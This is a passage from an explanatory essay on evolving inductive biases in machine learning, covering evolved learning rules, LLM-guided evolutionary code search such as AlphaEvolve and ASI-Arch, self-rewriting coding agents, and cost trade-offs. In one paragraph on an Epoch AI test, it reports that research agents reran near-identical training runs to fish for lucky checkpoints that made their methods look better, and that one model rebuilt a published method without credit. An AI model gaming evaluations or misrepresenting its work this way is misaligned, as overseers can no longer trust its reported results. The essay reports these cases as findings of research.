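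This is good evidence that a learning rule can contain a useful inductive bias, although the test used only one new kind of damage, closely related to a familiar one. The genome was also five times as large as a list of the weights, the opposite of a genomic bottleneck. In 2021, Joachim Pedersen and Risi shrank the genome from 61,440 numbers to 1,920 by repeatedly merging similar rules during evolution. Each rule then applied to 32 connections on average, and the robot coped better with unfamiliar conditions.

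A learning rule can also depend on a third neuron. In a 2008 experiment by Andrea Soltoggio and colleagues, evolution could add neurons that turned learning up or down elsewhere in the network. Networks evolved this way did better than purely Hebbian ones in a maze with two turns, where the location of the largest reward sometimes changed. When the researchers switched off the extra neurons' influence, the agents still moved through the maze without crashing but no longer remembered where the reward was.

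Basile Confavreux and colleagues used a similar search to study brains. In 2020 they described possible learning rules by a general formula and adjusted its coefficients until an initially random network performed a chosen function. For a single neuron that had to find the main pattern of variation in its inputs, the search recovered Oja's rule, a known version of Hebb's rule that keeps weights from growing without limit. In a network of spiking neurons, many different rules could do the same job, so a rule's success at a task is weak evidence that brains use it.

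Work on evolved synaptic rules has remained mostly in robotics and neuroscience, and none of these rules has replaced gradient descent in large networks.

### When can the outer loop use gradients?

An outer loop can avoid random mutation if it can calculate how a small change in the starting point or learning rule would alter the final result, which means following the change through every step of the inner loop. In the earlier example of a network with one weight, each training step halved the distance to the target. Moving the starting weight by 1 therefore moves the trained weight by 1/2 after one step, but by only 1/2^20, or about a millionth, after 20 steps, so the outer gradient almost vanishes. If each step instead enlarged small differences by half, as can happen in an unstable system, 20 steps would multiply the effect by more than 3,000, and the gradient would be useful only for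 tiny changes.

The calculation also needs memory for the intermediate steps, and it requires second derivatives when the inner loop is gradient descent. MAML has both requirements, which evolution strategies avoid because they use only the final score. *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning* describes a version of MAML in which both loops search without gradients. This version allowed a four-legged robot trained only in simulation to adapt to weaker motors and a 500-gram load in the real world.

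In other cases there is no gradient. A spiking neuron either fires or doesn't, and an operation in a program might be addition or multiplication, with nothing in between. Sigaud (2022) notes in *Combining Evolution and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Policy Search* that gradient descent cannot be applied to a network whose structure changes between episodes. Even where a gradient exists, reinforcement learning has to estimate it from a limited sample of actions, and the estimate can be badly wrong.

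Gradients through the inner loop can sometimes be very effective. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to discover a reinforcement-learning rule, published in *Nature* in 2025. The rule is a neural network that receives an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and returns targets towards which the agent adjusts its behaviour and predictions. Many agents learned with this rule across 57 Atari games. The outer loop then backpropagated through a short series of the agents' updates to trace how each parameter of the rule had affected their later rewards, and changed the rule accordingly.

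Finding the best rule took about 600 million steps of play in each game. The rule outperformed the leading hand-designed methods on those games and also worked well on other sets of games that the search had not used. Oh and colleagues chose a form for the rule that gradients could pass through. This gave the outer loop a slope for every parameter, whereas AutoML-Zero had to test each changed program separately. The drawback is that the rule is a network of learned weights, which is hard to interpret, while Lion fits into three lines that an engineer can read and simplify.

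Evolution and reinforcement learning can also work together. CEM-RL, one of 45 combined algorithms that Sigaud surveys, applies gradient steps from reinforcement learning to half of an evolving population of networks. It then tests all the networks, and selection discards those that the gradient steps have made worse.

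## What changes when a language model proposes the mutations?

Random changes to a computer program usually break it, which is one reason searches like Primer's had to test tens of thousands of candidates. A language model trained on large amounts of code can propose changes that have some reason behind them and are likely to produce a program that runs. Since 2023, several groups have used such models in place of random mutation while keeping the rest of the evolutionary loop.

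### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-known of these systems is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a process that works roughly as follows:

1. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores.
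2. The system picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with several others as inspiration.
3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with instructions and any background the user has provided.
4. A language model replies with an edit, which quotes lines of the parent program and gives new lines to replace them.
5. The evaluator runs the edited program, starting with easy tests so that poor programs drop out early.
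6. The database stores promising programs with their scores, and the system returns to step 2.

Selection happens through the database, which favours high-scoring programs but also keeps different kinds. In an illustrative example, the parent is a small image classifier with 86 per cent accuracy. The language model increases the number of layer blocks from three to six and replaces the optimiser Adam with AdamW. Its output includes the explanation that the network needs more capacity and stronger regularisation. The evaluator then tests the edited program.

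FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor from 2023, needed millions of samples from a language model to evolve functions of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve needs thousands and can evolve programs hundreds of lines long.

### Mutations that contain human knowledge

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which reports later results from AlphaEvolve, says the system's loop "mimics natural selection". This is accurate for copying and scoring, because a program leaves descendants if it scores well, whatever reasons the model gave for writing it. But mutations in nature arise regardless of what the organism needs, while the language model receives the goal, the parent's score and a record of other attempts.

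Using a language model to propose mutations affects the transmission term in the Price equation, which measures how offspring differ from their parents. Random mutations mostly lower scores or leave them unchanged, so any rise in the population's average score has to come from selection. A good language model could make the transmission term positive. If its edits raised scores by 2 points on average, the population's average score would rise by 2 points per generation even if the system chose parents at random.

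In the earlier architecture searches, human knowledge entered through the search space or the first population. When a language model proposes the mutations, human knowledge also enters through each mutation, from the model's training data and the prompt. Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* explains that AlphaEvolve adds the user's background material to every prompt, and that up to 200,000 tokens works well.

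Such hints can determine whether a search succeeds. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI, found a record packing of 26 circles in a square after 150 generations, for about $12. Its standard prompt gives the best known result and suggests how to arrange the circles. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran it three times with this prompt in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, and it found the record packing every time. With a prompt containing very little domain knowledge, it found the packing in only one of three runs.

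### Kernels, optimisers and loss functions

Some of AlphaEvolve's results speed up training without changing what a network learns. According to Google DeepMind's announcement *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system sped up an important kernel (a low-level routine) for multiplying matrices by 23 per cent, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. It also sped up an attention kernel by up to 32.5 per cent. Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments firm Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers and improve the model's quality. As with Primer, the size of these gains depends on how well engineers had tuned the original.

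AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result came from changing a learning procedure. Strassen's 1969 method uses 49 scalar multiplications to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that searches for shorter methods by gradient descent. Over 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve replaced the optimiser, added noise to the gradients and rewrote the loss function. The resulting program found a method that uses 48 multiplications for complex matrices.

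One new part of the loss penalised numbers far from a whole or half number. This is an inductive bias because it steers the search towards solutions that can be exact. The researchers had asked for such numbers in the prompt, so the idea was not entirely the model's own. They also built the optimiser for one kind of problem, so its success there is weak evidence of how well it would train ordinary networks.

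Other searches also seem to be strongest at carrying out familiar ideas. The essay *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes TTT-Discover, a system from January 2026 that keeps training its language model during the search. It improved on the best human version of a kernel used in the protein model AlphaFold by more than 15 per cent. The engineers who set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". The essay contrasts this with Muon, an optimiser that people invented in 2024 during a public contest to train a small language model quickly, which cut the training time by 21 per cent.

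### New architectures

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, used language models to search for new kinds of linear attention. In ordinary attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation needed to compare its tokens. Linear attention avoids this by summarising the text in a fixed-size memory, and designs differ in how they update and read that memory. The baseline was DeltaNet, a human design that updates its memory to correct retrieval errors.

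Their system, ASI-Arch, ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters. Each new design started from one of the ten best so far, and the prompt included lessons from about 100 research papers. Fitness had three equal parts: improvement in loss, improvement on standard tests, and another language model's rating of the design. About 150 designs were then tested at 340 million parameters, where 105 achieved what Xu and colleagues call state-of-the-art results. Five were tested at 1.3 billion. The project took about 20,000 hours of processor time.

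The paper first appeared under the title *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the program that beat the world's best Go players. The results at 1.3 billion parameters are more modest:

| | DeltaNet | Mamba2, a rival human design | Five ASI-Arch designs, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on eight tests used in the search (%) | 55.8 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Accuracy on six new tests (%) | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.0 |
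| Training speed (tokens per second) | 5,063 | 4,476 | 3,916 |
| Peak memory (gigabytes) | 11.4 | 11.3 | 18.5 |

The paper's main claim is that its best design improved on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 did. But that design was the best of five finalists, and eight of the 14 tests used in the comparison had already guided the search. On the new tests, the average gain over DeltaNet was only 0.3 percentage points. All models trained on the same amount of text, although DeltaNet could have processed about 29 per cent more in the time the new designs needed.

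Rules drawn from the best 105 designs also helped three other families of model, which is another sign that the designs have some value. The gain was 2 points for one family and less than half a point for the other two. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) is not independent confirmation, because it reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 designs.

Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the source of each design's components. It attributed 52 per cent to the human literature, 38 per cent to lessons from earlier experiments, and 10 per cent to original ideas. Among the best 105 designs, the share from experiments rose to 45 per cent and the original share fell to 7 per cent.

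*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent search that used a fairer comparison. It gave all models the same total computation and rejected designs whose training steps took more than 1.2 times as long as those of the baseline, a newer human design called Gated DeltaNet-2. Sixteen copies of GPT-6 Astra acted as researchers with different scientific backgrounds, such as adaptive filtering. In 80 rounds, they trained and tested 63 designs with 150 million parameters each.

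The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory that contributes the same information to every query. The new memory learns from each error first, and the main memory then corrects the error that remains. The table compares Context-First DeltaNet with the baseline at two sizes. Lower is better for perplexity, and higher is better for the other two measures.

| | Baseline, 150 million | New design, 150 million | Baseline, 1.3 billion | New design, 1.3 billion |
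|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 34.9 | 33.8 | 16.1 | 15.7 |
| Common-sense questions (% correct) | 43.6 | 43.3 | 52.7 | 54.5 |
| Finding facts planted in a text (% correct) | 25.8 | 29.8 | 66.9 | 67.3 |

The advantage in perplexity persisted at the larger size, but most of the advantage in finding facts disappeared. The gain on common-sense questions looks large partly because the baseline did worse there than two older designs. The new design beat the better of those two by 0.6 points.

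An unsuccessful candidate led to the final design. One researcher had updated the main memory first, which lowered perplexity but made the other results worse. Another researcher worked out from this trade-off that the order should be reversed. A search that kept only the highest scorers might have discarded the candidate and the information it provided.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Evolutionary search can also be applied to the agents that write the code. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change would be an improvement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a practical version was not possible until powerful language-model agents arrived.

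In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to solve programming problems. In each round, it chooses agents from the archive and has them edit their own code. Working offspring join the archive, even if they score lower than their parents. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

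The language model's weights never changed, so the improvement came from better tools and working methods. The agents could not edit the rule for choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, a later system, Hyperagents, also lets agents change the procedure that modifies them.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants. An agent can score well and still have descendants that score poorly, just as the number of offspring a type has in one generation doesn't determine how it fares over many.

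### What does selection add?

If a language model already makes good changes, selection may add little. Suppose a solution needs three improvements, and the model makes each one in 1 per cent of its attempts. One attempt in a million will contain all three. A system that keeps each improvement as it appears needs about 300 attempts. But if the model makes each improvement half the time, one attempt in eight contains all three, and asking the model repeatedly works almost as well as keeping each improvement.

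Evolution helped in AlphaEvolve's own tests. Graphcore Research's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of the white paper, reports that performance fell significantly when the system kept prompting the model with the initial program instead of evolved ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that their coding agents improved less without the archive.

Gideoni and colleagues found much less benefit when they compared existing systems with two simple methods that never choose parents by score. Independent sampling asks a language model for many programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling works in rounds, and each prompt includes a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors. The last two columns show how often each simple method matched or beat the more complex system.

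| Task | Complex system | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems, $20 each | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten machine-learning competitions, 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten optimisation problems, 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Building on earlier programs therefore seems to help on some tasks, but choosing them by score has no clear benefit at these budgets. The comparison is an imperfect test of selection, because ShinkaEvolve also used cheaper models for some edits and ran only once on each mathematical problem. A better test would vary only how a single system chooses parents.

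Longer searches may also benefit more. One of the problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve, probably with a far larger budget, reached 593, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. But Gideoni and colleagues cite a later study in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each.

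Changing how the problem was formulated had more effect than changing the search method. For one inequality, where lower is better, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Reformulating the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions allowed every method to reach 0.3482.

Selection can also favour programs that scored well by luck. When Gideoni and colleagues searched for programs that answer competition mathematics questions, the winning programs' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points on new questions. Accuracy fell by only about 5 points when the model was asked several times and the most common answer was taken, which requires no search. AmoebaNet's search discarded old networks to limit the same problem.

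Some of the gains made late in an evolutionary run may be achievable without evolution. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) took single programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numerical settings with a standard optimiser. The tuned programs often matched or beat the best program from the whole run.

Better search strategies may still help. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports beating ShinkaEvolve and another open-source system, OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets. *EvoX* (2026) starts with random sampling and has a language model write a new search strategy whenever progress stalls. It reports beating similar systems on 96 per cent of its mathematical and systems tasks. Both results show that some evolutionary systems outperform others, but comparing them cannot measure what selection itself contributes.

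For architectures, Liu and colleagues tested selection among researchers rather than among programs. Their full system gave more turns to researchers whose recent designs had improved on the team's best, but still gave some turns to the others. Its best design scored 1.04 on a combined measure of improvement over the baseline. The best score was 0.76 when researchers took turns in a fixed order, 0.56 when they lost their private notes between turns, and 0.54 when they had no special backgrounds. Each figure comes from a single run, so the ranking is uncertain. The researchers could also read all earlier results and choose which designs to build on, so even the fixed-order version had a form of selection.

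### Inventing a training method

The successes so far have come from improving something that a computer can score, usually starting from a version that already works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published in October by the research group Epoch AI, tested a more open-ended ability. AI models were asked to invent a training method as good as SDPO, which people had recently published and the models had never seen. SDPO has a language model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The test used individual research agents that planned their own experiments, not an evolutionary search.

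Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. At equal training time, it achieved 15 per cent, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky result would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". An evolutionary search with a noisy evaluator can also favour candidates that scored well by chance, even if nobody intends to mislead.

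Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without crediting it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments failed. Neither fully matched the original result, so implementing an idea remained difficult even when the model had probably seen it before. The test covered only one human invention, and others might be easier or harder to match.

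Agents have done better with targets that are quick to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to devise training methods that reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Public tests measured success, and each attempt took about half an hour on one processor. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting from human ideas did not improve the agents' results.

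## Is evolving inductive biases worth its cost?

An automated search can find a useful inductive bias and still use more resources than the bias saves. Whether the search is worthwhile depends largely on how many later tasks can use the bias. Jonathan Baxter worked out the theory in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000).

### Sharing the cost between tasks

A learner's hypothesis space is the set of functions it can choose from. In this theory, the learner's bias is the choice of that space. The space must be large enough to contain a good solution, but small enough that a modest number of examples can identify that solution.

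In Baxter's model, the learner also chooses the hypothesis space. It receives *m* examples of each of *n* tasks from one environment, such as recognising different handwritten characters, and looks for a space that contains a good solution to every task. If *n* and *m* are large enough, the chosen space will very probably suit new tasks from the same environment about as well, on average, as it suits the original *n*.

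With only one task, the best possible bias is the solution itself, so learning a bias is no different from ordinary learning. Midler and Vazquez's networks are close to this case, because they evolved on the same task they later had to learn.

When the bias consists of features that a neural network computes from its input, the number of examples needed per task grows roughly as

*a* + *b*/*n*

Here *a* is the number of examples a learner needs if it already has the right bias, and *b* measures the complexity of the set of biases to choose from. Suppose the network's early layers compute *k* features, using *W* weights that all tasks share, and each task adds its own simple combination of the features. The formula becomes *k* + *W*/*n*. If *k* is 10 and *W* is 10,000, and we ignore constant factors, a single task needs about 10,010 examples, a hundred tasks need 110 each, and 10,000 tasks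 need 11 each. Learning the features takes about 10,000 examples in total, however many tasks there are, and a new task then needs only about 10 more.

The features are guaranteed to suit new tasks only if the number of training tasks also grows in proportion to *W*. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average error across tasks. If that average is 5 per cent, up to a quarter of new tasks could still have an error of 20 per cent or more.

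Sharing also doesn't help if the tasks have no useful features in common. Baxter calls the set of available hypothesis spaces the learner's "hyper-bias", and people still have to choose it. In *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, Baxter argues that this choice is easier, because assuming that good features exist is much easier than finding them. In one experiment, a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it to learn 2,600 others.

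The theory is about how many examples are needed, not how much computation, and it applies to any method of finding the bias. Baxter, for example, suggests using gradient descent to learn neural network features. The theory therefore supports learning biases from many tasks, but it doesn't specifically favour evolving them.

### When does a search pay for itself?

If a search costs *S* and its result saves *s* each time someone uses it, the search breaks even after

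*S* / *s* uses

For example, suppose a search takes 50,000 processor-hours and finds a design that cuts training from 1,000 processor-hours to 800. The search breaks even after 250 training runs. If a hand-designed improvement that took no compute to find would have cut training to 850 processor-hours, the search saves only 50 per run and needs 1,000 runs to break even. If only one search in four finds anything useful, each success takes 200,000 processor-hours on average, and breaking even takes 4,000 runs.

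If a training run takes a million hours and the new design still saves 20 per cent, that run alone saves four times as many hours as the original search used. If the saving shrinks to 1 per cent at that size, it takes five such runs to save as many hours as the search used. The value of a search therefore depends heavily on whether the design it finds still helps in large models.

The answer also depends on which resource is scarce. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a particle physics paper, notes that the ranking of two designs can change depending on whether one counts operations, processor-hours, energy or training examples. Built-in structure often saves examples but requires more computation per training step. At scale, it is worthwhile only if it helps more than using the same computation to train a simpler network on more data.

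### The case for searching

Zador's case rests on how little data animals need. A child would have to ask a question every second for most of a year to receive as many labelled examples as the image system Zador describes. Evolved structure explains some of the difference. For instance, monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces the first time they see them. By the break-even rule, even a very large search can be worthwhile for a species, because every member uses the result. Zador's evidence shows that good biases are valuable, but an engineer may have ways to find them that use fewer resources than evolution.

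Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, makes a more direct case for automation. AI-GAs, or AI-generating algorithms, would search for architectures and learning algorithms and create their own training environments. Clune argues that learned solutions tend to replace hand-designed ones. Vision researchers first programmed whole systems by hand, then combined hand-made edge detectors with learning, and from about 2012 trained the entire system. Clune expects the same shift for architectures and learning algorithms. Hand design would also eventually require someone to combine dozens of separately invented parts, which may be harder than inventing them.

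Baxter's theory supports the emphasis on environments, since a learner needs many related tasks to find a general bias. Clune considers the environments the least understood part of the plan. A score that measures the final goal may give no guidance at the start. An IQ test, for example, would be useless for breeding intelligence from bacteria, because the bacteria would fail it equally.

Clune also argues that the approach is the only one we know can work, because natural selection has already produced human intelligence. But Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in 10^1000, anyone able to ask how it arose would live on such a planet. Our existence therefore shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but is much weaker evidence that it can do so reliably.

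Developments since 2019 only partly support Clune. He cited AmoebaNet's record on ImageNet as a sign that automated search would replace hand-designed architectures, but most language models still use an architecture that people designed.

Sakana AI (2026), the company behind ShinkaEvolve, argues for looking beyond the transformer. In September it announced a research group for long-term, speculative work, on the grounds that biological intelligence learns continuously and generalises from far less data. The company points out that neural networks had existed for decades before they overtook their rivals, so a better approach might look worse at first. This is a reasonable argument for exploring new biases, but not for using evolution to find them, since the group's examples include hand-designed methods, such as a training rule inspired by theories of the brain.

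### How much computation did evolution use?

Shulman and Bostrom estimated what it would take to replay the evolution of nervous systems on a computer. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. With 100,000 neurons each, a deliberately high figure, they have 10^24 neurons in total, and other animals might raise that to 10^25. Simulating a neuron for one second takes roughly 1 to 10^10 operations, depending on the detail. To replay a billion years in one year, they conclude, a computer would have to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. (The inputs they list actually give a lower end of about 10^34.)

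Ajeya Cotra estimated the total number of operations in a 2020 forecast of when AI might match human abilities. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) quotes the calculation, which treats the average ancestor as similar to a tiny worm:

10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 operations

At 10^21 operations per second, a computer would need about 3 trillion years for this. That speed is 100,000 times that of the fastest supercomputer when Shulman and Bostrom wrote.

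Both calculations count only what happens inside brains. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor"* objects that brains respond to their surroundings, so a simulation would need to include those too. Simulating them could take little computation or an enormous amount. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists estimates from 10^45 operations, based on the thermodynamics of the whole Earth, to 10^60 for simulating the planet molecule by molecule.

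An engineered search could also need far less computation than nature used. Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons:

- Engineers already have electricity and computers, so they don't need to evolve a metabolism.
- They can select directly for intelligence, while natural selection also acted on traits such as resistance to parasites.
- They can avoid repeating mutations that are known to be fatal.
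- They can set tests that become harder gradually, and move a search that is stuck on a local peak.
- A simple artificial world may be enough, and a test of ability could be much shorter than a lifetime.

The suggested savings from an engineered version of evolution are 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Saving 5 orders would reduce Cotra's figure of 10^41 operations to 10^36, which is still far too many to run. Saving 25 would leave 10^16, which a laptop performing 10^12 operations per second could finish in under three hours. We can't tell from such a wide range whether the engineered version is practical.

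Cotra gave only 10 per cent weight to the idea that training would require as much computation as evolution did. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that many of the assumptions in Cotra's forecast have held up, but that its central date for human-level AI, in the 2050s, now looks too late.

These figures are also for a much larger goal than finding one useful bias. The search that found the Lion optimiser, for example, used a tiny fraction of this computation.

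### Does the bitter lesson favour evolution?

Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, while programs built around human understanding of chess fell behind. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In Sutton's account, built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then slows and the knowledge may even hinder it.

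In this essay, Sutton objects to building in what people have discovered and recommends that researchers "build in only the meta-methods" that can discover structure, though people often cite the essay against inductive biases in general. Evolutionary search is such a method. But Sutton's argument also requires a method to use computation well, and evolution often does this less well than gradient descent, as Sarkar and colleagues found when they trained a language model from scratch.

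The cost of human labour is a better argument for automation. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in symmetry, notes that in large companies the main constraint is often the time people spend developing and debugging a model. If computation keeps getting cheaper while researchers' time does not, automated search will become more attractive.

Byrnes nevertheless expects people to write the learning algorithm for human-level AI. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues that automated design is best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier, for example, runs in a fraction of a second but must account for the shape and colour of every kind of truck. A learning algorithm may run for weeks on a supercomputer, so searching for one takes a lot of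 compute. It also often rests on a few simple principles, so people have a good chance of inventing it themselves. Engineers likewise developed aircraft by studying birds and aerodynamics, not by evolving them.

This argument has weakened. Byrnes wrote that no automated search seemed to have produced a leading learning algorithm from scratch. Oh and colleagues' reinforcement-learning rule is now a partial exception, although people chose its general form. Engineers can also reduce the computation a search needs by testing candidates on small models. Language models can now write and test learning algorithms, so people are no longer the only possible source of designs based on reasoning about the problem.

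### Can scale replace built-in structure?

The vision transformer is the best-known evidence that more training data can make up for a weaker inductive bias. It overtook convolutional networks after training on very large collections of images. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the network, which cuts an image into patches and treats them like words in a text. But *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* reports that older convolutional networks later reached similar accuracy with modern training procedures, so the original comparison had underestimated them.

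*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compared artificial networks with activity in the visual areas of primate brains. Fully convolutional networks matched this activity well even before training. Networks with weaker biases needed more images to match it equally well, and the differences shrank with more data.

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 language models with ten kinds of architecture. The plain transformer improved most steadily with size. The table shows how three of the architectures scored on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The tiny models have 16 to 19 million parameters, and the largest have 2.2 to 2.9 billion.

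| Size | Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Lightweight convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 | 51.3 |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 | 59.9 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 | 63.6 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 | 65.6 |
| Largest | 81.5 | 78.3 | 64.1 |

The Evolved Transformer did slightly better than the transformer at the two smallest sizes and worse at the others. At the largest size it had fewer parameters but used more computation. The convolutional models stopped improving, and Tay and colleagues suggest that these models are poorly suited to tasks that require comparing different parts of a text.

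Some built-in structure still helped at the largest size. A transformer with gated units, a human design, scored 82.9 there, the best of the models listed here. But it scored only 74.3 at the next size down, so individual scores are clearly noisy. All models used training settings based on those of an ordinary transformer, which may have put the other architectures at a disadvantage.

A bias can even become more valuable with scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict how atoms interact. If a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Some of the networks had this symmetry built in, a property called equivariance, and their errors fell faster as computation increased. Suppose one network's error falls as *C*^(−0.2) and another's as *C*^(−0.3), where *C* is the amount of computation. A thousand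 times more computation then divides the first error by about 4 and the second by about 8.

This result conflicts with Sutton's advice, which lists symmetries among the things not to build in. A likely explanation is that the rotational symmetry is exact, so more data never contradicts it. By contrast, the locality assumed by a convolution holds only approximately for images and even less well for language.

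Engineers can also supply a bias that training can override. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) describes earlier work that put spatial structure into a transformer's starting weights without changing its architecture. This improved results on small and medium image datasets and remained competitive on large ones. Evolved starting weights could have the same advantage.

Today's standard designs can probably be improved. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) found that replacing the nonlinear functions in small transformers often made them learn faster and generalise better. It suggests that poor biases may be one reason developers need ever larger models, though its experiments were tiny. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) adds that choosing an architecture for a particular kind of data still depends largely on trial and error. A search can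 automate this process if each test takes little enough compute.

### Other ways to obtain a bias

Evolutionary search has at least four rivals.

| Source of the bias | Main cost | Works best when |
|---|---|---|
| Hand design | Researchers' time | People understand the structure of the problem |
| Pretraining | A large amount of data and computation, paid once | Later tasks resemble the training data |
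| Gradient-based meta-learning | Memory and computation to trace effects through training | The inner loop is short and smooth |
| Copying brain wiring | Years of microscopy and analysis | An animal already solves a similar problem |
| Evolutionary search | Many training runs or tests | There is no usable gradient and each test is cheap |

Pretraining is the hardest alternative to beat. It is very expensive, but one model can serve a huge number of later tasks, so the cost per task can be small. An evolved bias for the same tasks must improve on what the pretrained model already provides. Evolution has a better chance where little suitable data exists, or where it can improve pretraining.

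Gradient-based meta-learning can give a neural network a bias that people can describe. In 2025 Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths started with a Bayesian model that made some artificial languages more probable than others. They generated many languages from it and used MAML to find starting weights from which a network could learn a new one quickly. The network could then learn formal patterns from a few examples, as a Bayesian model can, and aspects of English grammar from ordinary sentences. However, people had specified which languages were probable, so the method transferred a known bias rather than discovering one.

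Copying the measured wiring of a brain would use the result of a search that evolution has already done. Zador pointed to a project to map every synapse in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, and the researchers published their map in 2025. But such a map shows the brain of an animal that has already learned, so it mixes inherited wiring with the effects of experience. It also doesn't directly show how synapses change during learning.

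In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues gave an artificial network the measured wiring of part of the fruit fly's visual system. The wiring map leaves out some of the circuit's parameters, so they used gradient descent to find values that let the network detect motion. Many of the network's units then responded like the corresponding neurons in real flies, which is good evidence that wiring strongly constrains what a circuit does. The study did not test whether the copied wiring would help a network learn other tasks.

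### Do machines still need what animals inherit?

In 2019 Zador wrote that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old's language, reasoning or common sense. By the end of 2026, this was clearly out of date for language and for many kinds of reasoning. Sakana AI, which argues for a change of direction, acknowledges that current systems can discuss almost any topic expertly and write entire applications. AI systems have also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

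Zador also wrote that no machine could build a nest, stalk prey or load a dishwasher. The dishwasher claim is no longer true as stated, because in September 2025 the robotics company Figure showed a humanoid robot loading one, controlled by a neural network. But a manufacturer's demonstration doesn't establish that a robot can cope with unfamiliar kitchens as flexibly as an animal copes with unfamiliar surroundings.

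The order of these advances is also evidence against Zador's argument. Zador suggested aiming for the intelligence of a mouse first, because language and reasoning might be a small step from there. But machines learned to write essays and prove theorems without first acquiring a mouse's physical skills. Zador also argued that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities, and the success of transformers makes this much less plausible.

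The argument about data has held up better. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its 2024 language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. This ratio exaggerates the inefficiency of the training method, because the model also learned programming languages and far more facts than any child knows.

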